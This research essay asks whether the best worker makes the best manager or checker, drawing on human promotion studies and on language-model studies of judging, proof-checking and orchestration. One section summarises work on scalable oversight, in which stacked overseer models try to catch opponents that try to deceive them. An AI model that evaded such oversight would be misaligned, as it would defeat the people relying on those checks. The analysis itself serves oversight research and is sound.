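*On the Peter Principle* (Fetta, Harper and colleagues, 2012) added social networks and behaviour such as envy and a sense of unfairness. The Peter principle still lowered efficiency, but possibly by less than the original simulation suggested. When there was no clear evidence that the principle applied, promoting on merit gave the best results at both the high and the low end. *The Social Dynamics of the Peter Principle* replaced the single competence score with several skills and let employees conform to what they thought the organisation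 expected. It also concluded that organisations should promote their best employees.

Rajguru, Churchill and Graham summarise a model by Farias and colleagues in which employees also have several skills and gradually improve at the ones their current job requires. If employees learn quickly enough, promoting the best again beats random promotion, and Farias and colleagues consider learning more important in practice than the similarity between jobs. A language model whose weights stay fixed doesn't improve this way, so a designer would have to train it for the overseer's job or give it some record of its experience.

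The 2025 simulation mentioned earlier, by Rajguru, Churchill and Graham, has the same title as the original Catania paper. It follows 100,000 employees on five levels for 100 steps. Each employee has four skills between 0 and 1: technical, management, compliance and soft skills. Performance in a job is a weighted average of these. In the first job, technical skill has a weight of 0.9 and soft skills 0.1. The simulation uses two versions of the career ladder. In one, the weights change sharply, with technical skill falling to 0.5 in the second job and 0 from the third job upwards. In the other, they change gradually, and technical skill still has a weight of 0.2 at the top.

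Efficiency here is the average performance of all employees, with no extra weight for higher posts. It started at 0.548 on the sharply changing ladder and 0.481 on the gradual one.

| Promotion rule | Final efficiency, sharp changes | Promotions that lowered performance | Final efficiency, gradual changes | Promotions that lowered performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | 0.549 | 88.1% | 0.585 | 88.8% |
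| Random | 0.535 | 52.0% | 0.524 | 49.2% |
| Merit with demotion | 0.569 | 61.8% | 0.582 | 77.2% |
| Merit with training | 0.596 | 63.4% | 0.633 | 33.9% |

Under random promotion, about as many people got better as got worse when they changed jobs, so there was hardly any Peter effect. But the organisation was less efficient on both ladders than under merit promotion. Promotion by seniority, which also ignores skill, did slightly worse than random promotion.

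A recruit with a technical skill of 0.95 and 0.5 in everything else shows how both can be true. On the sharply changing ladder, this person scores 0.905 in the first job and 0.725 in the second, while a recruit chosen at random would be expected to score 0.5 in either. The promotion looks like a failure when the person's second score is compared with the first, but it is a success compared with promoting someone at random, which is the comparison Lazear recommended. In the third job, where technical skill no longer counts, the same person would score 0.5 and have no advantage.

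Agent 315680, one of the simulated employees, had a longer version of this career. It scored 0.975 in its first job, then 0.883, 0.808 and 0.762 in the next three, and was never promoted again. This is the path Peter described, although the final score was well above what an average recruit would achieve.

Promotion on merit also benefits because the jobs are more alike than their labels suggest. Recruits' four skills are independent and equally variable, so the correlation between their performance in two jobs follows from the skill weights. On the sharply changing ladder, it is 0.84 between the first and second jobs, 0.50 between the second and third, and above 0.9 after that, so even on this ladder each step is far from the Peter hypothesis. Promoting someone directly from coding to a management job would be much closer to it, because the correlation between the first and third jobs is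 only 0.04. These figures apply to new recruits and would differ among people who had already been selected.

Merit promotion can also miss good managers. Agent 333705 had almost perfect management and compliance skills but a technical skill of only 0.59, and scored 0.60 in the first job. Under a rule that gave length of service 30% of the weight, the agent was promoted after 12 years and reached the top job three steps later with a score of 0.97. Rajguru, Churchill and Graham think pure merit promotion would probably have left the agent at the bottom. But overall efficiency was slightly lower under the mixed rule than under merit promotion, finishing at 0.547 on the sharply changing ladder and 0.579 on the gradual one.

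The demotion rule sent people back if their performance fell by 0.05 or more on promotion, and barred them from trying again. It helped when the jobs changed sharply, but on the gradual ladder it was slightly worse than leaving people where they were. Training gave each promoted employee a one-time improvement in technical and management skill, largest for those in the middle of the range. Training produced the best result on both ladders, but Rajguru, Churchill and Graham trained only people promoted on merit. Some of the gain would probably have appeared with random promotion too, since training adds skill to the organisation whoever receives it.

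The results come from one run for each rule and ladder. With so many employees, chance is unlikely to explain merit promotion's lead over random promotion, but the lead of 0.013 on the sharply changing ladder is small enough that different job weights might reverse it. The simulation also counts the full loss of each star from the bottom level against merit promotion, because a recruit with random skills takes the star's place. If the organisation could copy its stars and keep the originals in their old jobs, merit promotion's lead should be larger.

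## What human managers show: promoted salespeople and managers chosen by lottery

The simulations had to assume how well skill in one job carries over to the next. Economists can estimate this for people from promotion records. Sales is a good occupation to study because a salesperson's output can be measured in money and a sales manager does different work, mostly planning, coaching and setting quotas.

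*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) uses records from a company whose software calculates sales commissions. The records cover 156 million transactions at 131 American firms from 2005 to 2011. The firms had 38,843 sales workers and promoted 1,553 of them to manager.

Good sellers were much more likely to be promoted. The average worker had a 0.23% chance of promotion in any month. A worker who sold twice as much as a comparable colleague at the same firm was about a third more likely to be promoted. Being the top seller on a team added another 0.66 percentage points to the monthly chance, after accounting for the amount sold.

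### How the best sellers did as managers

Managers at these firms leave the selling to their teams, so Benson and colleagues judged them by *manager value added*, which is how much more the same salespeople sell under one manager than under others. They estimated it with a regression:

log(1 + sales) = worker effect + manager effect + firm-and-month effect + experience + error

The worker effect is the salesperson's usual level of sales, so a manager gets no credit for inheriting a strong team. The firm-and-month effect removes booms and slumps. The manager effect is then estimated from salespeople who changed managers. If someone sells 20% more after moving to a new manager, and nothing else has changed, the new manager gets the credit.

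Benson and colleagues compared 1,039 managers' sales before promotion with the value they later added as managers. Compared with another manager, one who had sold twice as much lowered each subordinate's sales by 6.1%. This estimate is only borderline significant, but the effect is clearer, at about 7%, for the 792 managers whose new teams included no former teammates. Without adjustments, the relationship for all 1,039 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.13. The true correlation may be stronger, because noise in the value-added measure pulls it towards zero.

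Lazear's regression to the mean can't explain a negative correlation, because in his model the best sellers still make better managers on average than weaker sellers. A team's lucky spell could produce a misleading result, since its sales would fall back just as one of its members became its manager. But that wouldn't affect managers who moved to a different team, and the pattern was at least as strong among them.

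### The people the firms passed over

A more serious problem is that nobody can observe how well the people who stayed in sales would have managed. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of four kinds of candidate: good at both jobs, good only at selling, good only at managing, and bad at both. It promotes everyone except those who are bad at both. All the weak sellers it promotes are good managers, but only half of the strong sellers are. The correlation between the two skills is therefore −0.5 among the people promoted, although it was zero among all the candidates.

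Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline promotions. Firms promote more people in some months than in others, and the borderline cases are workers who were promoted only because their firm was promoting many people that month. To identify them, the researchers used that month's promotion rate in the firm outside the worker's own team. If a firm holds everyone to the same standard of managerial promise, borderline strong sellers and borderline weak sellers should turn out to be equally good managers. Economists use the same reasoning to detect discrimination.

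| Sales before promotion | Value added of borderline managers |
|---|---|
| Lowest third | +0.62 |
| Middle third | −0.02 |
| Highest third | −0.50 |

These figures are on a logarithmic scale, so −0.50 means that subordinates sell about 40% less than they would under an average manager, and +0.62 means about 85% more. The individual estimates are imprecise, but differences this large between the three groups would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004). The firms evidently set a lower standard for promoting their best sellers, and could have had better managers by promoting fewer of them.

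This comparison doesn't measure the transfer correlation among all candidates. A firm could lower its promotion standard so far for star sellers that the borderline ones manage badly, even if selling and managing skill usually go together. To cover all candidates, Benson and colleagues fitted a statistical model that corrects for who was promoted, assuming that the unmeasured influences are normally distributed. In that model too, better salespeople made worse managers.

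They then used it to predict how well each promoted worker's teammates would have managed. On a scale where promoted workers averaged 0, their teammates averaged 0.12, and the most promising person on each team averaged 0.28. Benson and colleagues conclude that the firms did slightly worse than they would have by promoting at random.

The gain from a real lottery would be a little below 0.12, because the lottery would sometimes pick the person the firm had chosen anyway. On a team of five, it would be about 0.10, or roughly 10% more sales per subordinate. Choosing the most promising person would raise sales by about 30%, so the lottery would achieve around a third of the possible improvement. These are predictions, since none of the firms held a lottery. They also leave out the sales a firm loses when a top seller stops selling, and Benson and colleagues note that the 30% would be higher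 if it included them.

The number of colleagues a worker usually shared credit with on a sale was another clue to managerial skill. People who shared more credit tended to become better managers, but firms were less likely to promote them. More than 40% of workers had made all their sales alone over the past year, and firms were more likely to promote these "lone wolves", who tended to manage worse. Benson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because the relationship between sharing credit and value added as a manager was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at borderline promotions.

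### Why a firm might accept worse managers

The firms may not have been making a mistake, because the prospect of promotion also encourages people to sell. A firm could pay larger bonuses instead, but big differences in pay between colleagues can cause resentment, and many people value the title itself. Promoting people on their sales figures also protects the firm from accusations of favouritism.

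Sales are also hard to fake, but if firms promoted people for sharing credit, workers could add one another's names to sales they had made alone. This may be why firms make so little use of shared credit, even though it seems to predict good management.

Some of the firms' behaviour fits this explanation. Firms that paid more of their workers' earnings as commission and bonuses, and so had less need to use promotion as a reward, gave sales less weight when choosing managers. Firms with larger teams, where a bad manager does more harm, also gave sales less weight, and doubling the average team size weakened the link between sales and promotion by almost 30%. Passing over a top seller also had a downside. A year after a promotion, workers who had outsold the promoted teammate were 23 percentage points less likely to still be at the firm than similar workers who had not. The passed-over top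 sellers who stayed sold less for about three months and then recovered.

The 30% is therefore an estimate of what firms give up in management, and they would not necessarily gain that much by changing their policy. To justify the current policy, the incentive benefits of promotion would have to be at least that large.

Most of these benefits disappear when the candidates are language models. A model with fixed weights doesn't write better code because the best coder will become the manager, and it doesn't resign when another model gets the post. If the correlation is negative, a designer who promotes the best worker gets worse oversight and no extra effort. Developers do respond to such a rule, though. If customers choose overseers by their coding scores, companies have a reason to train their models for coding tests.

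The argument about faking therefore still applies. A company can inflate its model's score on a public benchmark by training on similar problems, and agents that rate one another, as in DRF, could exchange high ratings. A designer has good reason to prefer a measure that is hard to manipulate, but a private test of checking or managing could meet that need as well as a worker score.

### Groups that drew their leader by lot

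The lottery at the sales firms was hypothetical, but psychologists and economists have held real ones. In *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, Haslam, McGarty and colleagues (1998) found that groups with randomly chosen leaders did better on a survival task than groups with systematically chosen leaders. In a second experiment, groups with random leaders did better than groups with no leader. According to Martin's (2003) summary in a letter to colleagues, one task was to decide which items would be most useful after a minibus overturned in the desert.

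According to Martin, some of the other groups chose a leader informally, and in others the post went to whoever scored highest on a leadership questionnaire. None selected a leader by performance on the survival task, so the experiments don't compare a lottery with merit promotion. Haslam and colleagues suggest that chosen leaders may assert their superiority and weaken the group's sense of common purpose. It isn't clear that a team of language models would have this problem.

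A much larger experiment compared a lottery with volunteering. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, brought 555 people to a laboratory at the University of Essex and put them in teams of one manager and two workers. Each team had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and its score was the lowest of its three subject scores. The manager solved problems too, but also decided who worked on which subject and could change this at any time. Only the manager could see the team's overall score, and the manager had to ask the workers to find out which subject was lowest.

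Before the teams formed, everyone rated how much they wanted to be a manager, from 1 to 10. In 20 sessions the people with the highest ratings became managers, and in the other 19 managers were chosen by lottery. Managers and workers earned the same on average.

Teams with self-selected managers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams with lottery managers, or about 0.10 lower after adjusting for the skills and backgrounds of their members. The evidence for this gap is weak. The unadjusted difference has a p-value of 0.09. The calculation also treats all 728 teams as separate observations, although each manager led up to four of them and the lottery applied to whole sessions, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. In the final version, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026) still conclude that self-selected managers did worse.

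The most likely reason is overconfidence. People who wanted to manage overrated their own performance more than other people did. Among the self-selected managers, those who described themselves as good with people tended to do worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

The lottery's success against volunteers is no argument against merit promotion, because choosing volunteers is very different from choosing the best workers. The nearest equivalent to choosing volunteers among AI agents would be to make whichever model rates itself most highly the manager, which a designer who relies on worker scores doesn't do.

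### Random assignment as a way to measure managers

The Essex experiment also used chance for a second purpose, which was to find out who managed well. Whether they had volunteered or won the lottery, managers led four teams in succession, each with randomly assigned workers. Weidmann and colleagues first predicted a team's score from how well its members had solved similar problems alone:

team score = b₁ × manager's own skill + b₂ × workers' skill + remainder

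A manager's contribution is the average difference between actual and predicted scores across the four teams. One team might beat its prediction only because three people happened to get on well, but a manager whose teams keep beating the prediction is probably the cause. Weidmann and colleagues found that a manager one standard deviation above average raised a team's score 0.22 standard deviations above what the members' problem-solving skill would predict.

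Randomly assigning teams to candidates lets an organisation compare them as managers and appoint the best. The experiment's success in measuring managers this way is not evidence for appointing them by lottery, since a lottery reveals nothing about the candidates.

Four teams are too few to judge one manager reliably. By a rough calculation from the published figures, only about a fifth of the variation in managers' four-team averages reflects lasting differences between them, and the rest is luck. Each manager would need about 17 teams for lasting differences to account for half. Weidmann and colleagues suggest that firms could run group tests like theirs for prospective managers, but think that rotating candidates through real teams would be too costly and disruptive. Language models can work with many more teams in an afternoon, so measuring them by rotation is much more practical.

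### Skill tests did better than the lottery

Among managers chosen by lottery, two tests taken beforehand predicted who would do well. One was a standard test of abstract reasoning, with a correlation of 0.22. The other was the Assignment Game, in which the player matches workers to tasks while keeping track of many numbers, with a correlation of 0.23. Personality, age, gender and work experience did not reliably predict success.

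Weidmann and colleagues then estimated the effect of choosing managers by these tests, by looking at the top third of lottery managers on each one. The top third at the Assignment Game were 0.7 standard deviations better at managing than the self-selected group. They were also significantly better than lottery managers in general and than managers who had been the best at solving problems alone. This estimate is probably too high, because each group had only about 30 people and the same data were used both to find the best test and to measure its benefit. But the Assignment Game is close to part of a manager's job, so a test of this kind plausibly predicts management better than chance.

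The comparison with the best problem-solvers needs more care, because Weidmann and colleagues subtracted the effect of a manager's own problem-solving when they calculated the manager's contribution. Good workers therefore had little chance of scoring highly.

However, a manager who was one standard deviation better at the problems raised the team's raw score by 0.21 standard deviations. The same improvement in one of the two workers would raise it by about 0.19, judging from the estimate for both workers together. Managers solved problems too, so this suggests that a good problem-solver helped the team about as much in either role.

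If skill is normally distributed, these estimates imply that making the best third of participants managers would have gained their teams about 0.23 standard deviations from better managers and lost them about 0.20 from weaker workers. The loss would have cancelled nearly all of the gain. A designer who copied the best models would avoid that loss. But if the managing model only delegates, as ODSA's does, its problem-solving wouldn't add to the team's output, and most of the gain might disappear too.

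Good managers in the experiment differed from bad ones in three ways. They more often began by giving each person the most suitable subject. They made fewer monitoring errors, such as leaving someone on a subject that could no longer raise the team's score. An average manager's teams ended with such an error 13% of the time, compared with 7% for a manager one standard deviation better. Their workers also solved problems faster than the same people did under other managers, which Weidmann and colleagues attribute to motivation. Motivation explained about as much of the difference between managers as allocation and monitoring did together. An AI manager has to allocate and monitor, but it presumably doesn't have to keep its workers from getting bored, so some of what makes a person a good manager may not matter for an AI.

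### Store managers and teams of AI agents

Two further studies by Weidmann and colleagues tested whether the laboratory results hold at work. They found 73 of their managers on LinkedIn. Those who had managed one standard deviation better in the experiment received 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with an average of 0.25. This is limited support, because the sales firms' records suggest that employers often promote people for reasons other than how well they manage.

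The other study covered 225 managers at a large grocery chain. The chain is in Colombia, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Good managers can be as important as the entire team*. Headquarters moves managers between stores, mainly to develop their skills, and Weidmann and colleagues compared sales before and after these moves. A manager one standard deviation above average raised a store's sales by 25%, or about $4.1 million a year. The moves were not random, but the stores' earlier sales showed no obvious trend that would explain the rise.

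The Assignment Game also predicted success in the stores. Among the 94 managers with usable results, those who scored one standard deviation higher were better managers by 0.19 standard deviations. Abstract reasoning had predicted success in the laboratory but did not predict it in the stores. Weidmann and colleagues estimate that a store filling a vacancy from the top third of Assignment Game scorers would sell 4.6% more. The estimate rises to 16% when the store data are combined with the stronger laboratory results. The lower figure depends on fewer assumptions, but it may be too low because everyone in the sample was already a manager, which narrows the range of candidates.

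In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people each lead six teams of humans and six teams of language-model agents. The leader and three followers held different clues to a puzzle, such as why a machine had broken down, and the leader had to ask for the missing clues and give the final answer. People who led humans well also led AI agents well, with a correlation of 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for noise. Asking more questions helped with both kinds of team, but expressing positive emotion helped only with humans.

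The experiment provides another estimate of how much skill at the work helps a leader, although every leader was human, so it doesn't measure how well language models lead. The best predictor of a leader's total contribution was how well that person had solved a similar puzzle alone, and the relationship was positive. Replacing an average leader with one who was one standard deviation better raised a team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations, or by about 0.55 after removing the effects of puzzle-solving, abstract reasoning and typing speed. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.5 between these individual skills and the leader's contribution. The correlation was negative for salespeople, but a sales manager leaves the selling to others, whereas these leaders had to solve the puzzle themselves once they had the clues.

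## Do models that solve problems well also check answers well?

Economists studying salespeople had to estimate how well those who stayed in sales would have done as managers. Language models are easier to study because the same model can answer a set of problems as a worker and then judge other answers to those problems as a checker. Several research groups have measured the transfer correlation this way.

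Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 models as judges (five Qwen2.5, four Llama and two Gemma-2), with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each judge solved the problems itself, then chose between its own answer and one from another model. Seven models, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, supplied the other answers. Judge accuracy is the share of correct choices on problems where exactly one of the two answers was right.

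| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation between solving and judging | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 0.795 | 0.37 to 0.94 |
| MMLU | Factual knowledge | 0.708 | 0.19 to 0.92 |
| MBPP+ | Programming | 0.899 | 0.65 to 0.97 |

The intervals are rough estimates based on the number of judges, and they are probably too narrow because models from the same family resemble each other. By the earlier formula, correlations this high mean that merit promotion would achieve 71 to 90% of a perfect test's gain over a lottery.

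The design probably exaggerates the correlation, because one of the two answers is always the judge's own. Judges could produce a perfect correlation without checking anything, by always choosing their own answer. Against a rival that is right half the time, and whose successes are independent of the judge's, a judge that solves 80% of the problems would then choose correctly 80% of the time, and one that solves 40% would choose correctly 40% of the time. Real judges do favour their own answers to some extent.

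But the relationship doesn't depend entirely on this design. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), 21 models judged single answers, mostly from other models. Models that were better at solving problems again tended to judge answers more accurately.

If worker scores on a shortlist vary a third as much as those of Chen and colleagues' judges, the same adjustment as before lowers the three correlations to between 0.32 and 0.56.

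### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

A checker can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, therefore measured two rates:

true positive rate = share of correct answers that the checker accepts

true negative rate = share of incorrect answers that the checker rejects

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. A checker that accepts every answer has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

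Zhou and colleagues tested 14 open models and GPT-4o as both workers and checkers on 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in reasoning about short texts. Every model attempted each problem 64 times. A model's worker score is its share of correct attempts, and a problem's ease is measured by the average share of correct attempts on that problem across all models.

Over all problems together, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the worker score. But the pattern changed with difficulty.

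On medium problems, which the models solved 40 to 50% of the time, the correlation between solving and checking was above 0.9, but large differences in solving came with only small differences in checking. In mathematics, a model that solved about 80% of these problems had a balanced accuracy of about 0.75 when checking answers, while one that solved about 50% reached about 0.70.

On hard problems, checking stopped improving as the worker score rose. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one set of hard mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both checked answers with a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a checker must reach some threshold of solving ability before it can reliably check answers to such problems, and that none of their models had reached it.

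On the easiest problems, the stronger models had nearly the same worker scores. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, but their balanced accuracy as checkers differed by about 0.1. A benchmark on which every candidate scores close to 100% is therefore of little use for choosing the best checker.

Solving and checking are linked partly because models often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. On harder problems, they reject more correct answers because their own are wrong. When GPT-4o rejected correct answers to hard problems, its reasoning contained a mistake in its own solution 39.1% of the time.

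A checker that solves the problem itself and accepts only answers that match its own can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones. Its true positive rate is 0 and its true negative rate is about 50%, so its balanced accuracy is about 25%. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on hard text-reasoning problems, many of which had only three or four options.

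### Better workers make errors that are harder to catch

A checker's performance also depends on whose work it checks. On mathematics problems that every model got wrong at least once, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make arithmetic mistakes. Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Two checkers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict had the same difficulty with strong workers.

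*Hard2Verify* (2025) shows the same pattern with newer models and harder mathematics. Checkers found errors more easily in answers from Claude Sonnet 4 than in answers from the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the stronger models' errors when it was the checker.

A checker can end up in a job that is too hard for it without being promoted, which is a version of the Peter principle. A designer may test a checker on the current workers, find it good enough, and later replace the workers with better ones, which makes the same checker's job harder.

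Zhou and colleagues also asked when a strong checker is worth having. They compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by how far each raised the share of correct answers when only the accepted ones were kept. The two checkers were about equally useful in three situations:

- On easy problems, both accepted nearly all the correct answers.
- On very hard problems, neither checked well.
- With strong workers, both missed most of the errors.

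In all three situations, checking raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points. On text reasoning with the strongest worker, Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of the wrong answers than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was slightly better overall. Merit promotion has little advantage over a lottery in these situations because no checker adds much.

A strong checker helped weak and middling workers most. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B without checking, but only 2.5 points behind when GPT-4o checked both models' answers.

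### Why the correlation is weaker question by question

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. They had 11 models, from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B, judge answers from three weaker models on 21 tasks. Models that were better at answering were generally better at judging too. But on individual questions, whether a judge could answer correctly was only weakly related to whether it judged another model's answer correctly.

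They calculated this relationship separately for each judge, with three yes-or-no variables for every question. G is whether the judge answers correctly, J is whether its verdict on the worker's answer is correct, and A is whether the worker's answer is correct. The partial correlation between G and J removes the effect of A:

r(G,J given A) = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

The adjustment is necessary because the judges were too ready to call an answer correct. Their verdicts were therefore usually right when the worker was right, and workers tend to be right on easy questions that the judge can also answer. This would make solving and judging appear related even if being able to solve a question did not help the judge check an answer to it.

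Lin and colleagues report the partial correlation for 11 judges on each of three datasets. It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the other eight.

An invented example shows how a weak correlation within each model can exist alongside a strong one between models.

| Model | Questions it solves | Correct verdicts on questions it solves | Correct verdicts on questions it fails | Correct verdicts overall |
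|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 86% | 76% | 85% |
| B | 60% | 74% | 64% | 70% |
| C | 30% | 62% | 52% | 55% |

Across the three models, the correlation between solving and judging is 1. Within each model it is about 0.1, because solving a question makes a correct verdict only 10 percentage points more likely, and many other things affect a single verdict. Averaging over hundreds of questions cancels most of those influences and leaves the general difference between the models.

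A designer filling a post chooses between models, so the transfer correlation is the correlation across models between solving and checking. Lin and colleagues correctly warn that the best answerer may not be a reliable judge, but their question-by-question results are not good evidence for this. Those results matter for a different decision, how far to trust a particular verdict, because a checker that can solve a problem may still misjudge someone else's solution to it.

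How much a model's solving skill helps it check answers also depends on how the checking is set up. When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. On MMLU-Pro, this improved judging only for models that could answer more than half of the questions, because the others were comparing workers' answers with a reference that was usually wrong.

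### Overseers stacked on one another

The Peter principle describes a hierarchy with many levels, and some proposals for controlling very capable AI also use several levels. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives the expected chance of winning:

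chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's own rating minus the opponent's. Equal players each have a 50% chance. A player who is 400 points ahead has a 91% chance, and the opponent has 9%.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. They gave each of 14 models a separate rating as an overseer in four games. In one game, debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds and the overseer decides which is right. In the other three, the overseer must detect or contain an opponent that is trying to deceive it.

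They propose that overseer skill follows a line with two plateaus. If g is general ability, then

overseer rating = low plateau, if g is below g₁

overseer rating = low plateau + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂

overseer rating = high plateau, if g is above g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to do the job at all, and above g₂ it already does the job as well as possible, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. Engels and colleagues found all three ranges (below g₁, between g₁ and g₂, and above g₂) in a simple counting game they used as a trial. In debate, the judge's rating rose with general ability on three of the four question sets and was mostly flat on the fourth.

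If this is right, the Peter hypothesis holds on both plateaus, where extra ability doesn't improve oversight, and fails on the slope between them. Whether merit promotion works would then depend on how hard the overseer's job is for the candidates.

Every level of a stack has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game when both players have equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in the game. An overseer facing a model with 400 points more general ability then has an even chance of winning. With an intermediate model halfway between them, the overseer has a 200-point advantage at each of two steps and a 76% chance of winning each, so the stack succeeds 58% of the time. With three steps the chance falls to 56%, because there is one more step that can fail.

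Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7% in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other games, given a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps. The debate figure is only slightly better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

These rates are all projections from the fitted lines, since Engels and colleagues did not run a stack. Their models' general ratings also span only 274 points, so a gap of 400 is larger than any they observed.

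### Newer models and mathematical proofs

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. The best evidence on newer models comes from *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on writing and checking university-level proofs. A checker received credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if its explanation agreed with the experts'.

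Kong and colleagues compared solving and checking directly, using 31 doctoral-level problems and 91 proofs of them. They report rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two measures. The table adds the outcome of three ways of choosing a checker from their 11 candidates, two of which are GPT-5.5 at different levels of effort. Under merit promotion, the checker is GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, because it wrote the largest number of correct proofs.

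| Measure of checking | Rank correlation with proof-writing | Merit promotion | Random selection | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs rejected | 0.784 | 63.7% | 50.0% | 63.7% |
| Correct proofs accepted | −0.492 | 53.3% | 79.8% | 99.5% |
| Combined score, 91 proofs | 0.214 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 68.1 |
| Combined score, all 888 proofs | 0.62 | 64.9 | 57.8 | 65.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the first two measures, so it is low if either is low. The figures for the three selection methods and the correlation of 0.62 were calculated from the published scores. The last row compares proof-writing on the whole benchmark with checking on the larger set of 888 proofs, so the two scores are not based on the same set of problems.

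On the 91 proofs, choosing a checker at random would have done slightly better than promoting the best worker. The best proof-writer ranked only eighth as a checker, and the best checker, GLM-5.2, ranked only seventh as a writer. On the larger set, promoting the best worker did much better than choosing at random and almost as well as choosing the best checker. With so few candidates and proofs, the correlation of 0.214 is compatible with anything from a moderately negative relationship to a strong positive one.

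GPT-5.5 caught many flawed proofs but was too strict with correct ones. It rejected 95 correct proofs in the larger set, 94 of them because it treated something minor, such as a conventional omission, as a real error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, one of the weakest writers, rejected only 17 correct proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112. The strict checker may be preferable for jobs where accepting a flawed proof does more harm than rechecking a correct one, and skill at writing proofs is a good guide to finding such a checker.

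Instructions and training can considerably change how models rank as checkers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models, though up to 25% less consistent. With prompts designed for the smaller models' weaknesses, Qwen3.5-35B checked proofs as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Kong and colleagues also trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a poor worker, specifically to check proofs. On 94 proofs kept out of its training, its combined score, here for the verdict alone, rose from 61.5 to 79.1. That put it above GPT-5.5, the best worker in the pool, which scored 70.6. Requiring eight separate checks to agree before accepting a proof raised the trained model's score to 82.1.

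These correlations don't show whether the best available checker is good enough. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 20 models grade 48 olympiad solutions on a scale from 0 to 7. No model agreed with the expert grades as closely as two human experts agreed with each other.

### The Peter hypothesis on a shortlist

The Peter hypothesis is wrong about checking when the pool mixes weak and strong models. Worker scores and checking skill rise together in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, including across studies that measured checking in different ways. A designer who can copy models freely and has only worker scores should prefer a strong model to one drawn at random from such a pool.

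The evidence is much less clear when all the candidates are good. Without the two weakest proof-writers, the rank correlation in Kong and colleagues' results is about −0.44 on the 91 proofs and about 0.32 on the larger set. Among the remaining nine candidates, merit promotion would score three points lower than a lottery on the 91 proofs and nearly five points higher on the larger set. Neither correlation is reliably different from zero, so the Peter hypothesis could still be roughly true for a shortlist of strong models.

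## Do strong worker models make good managers of other agents?

A manager does more than judge finished answers, so the transfer correlation for managing may differ from the one for checking. To measure the correlation for managing, an experimenter would put several models in turn in charge of the same workers, and also score each model working alone. Only a few experiments have come close to this design, and each compared just two or three managers.

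### A table that is easy to misread

In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system whose manager can only hand a subtask to a new worker or submit the final answer, so it can't work on the task itself. For each subtask, the manager writes the instructions and chooses the background information, tools and model for the worker. Ruan and colleagues tested the system on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires steps such as searching the web and reading files.

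| Model | Correct when working alone | Correct in the managed system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.55% | 67.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.93% | 71.52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.09% | 80.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.70% | 67.87% |

The best lone worker came last in the managed system, and the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.4. This is not evidence of the Peter principle, because Gemini 3 Flash was the manager in all four rows and the models in the table were the workers. The last column measures how well each model worked under Gemini, so we can't use it to judge how well GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5 would manage.

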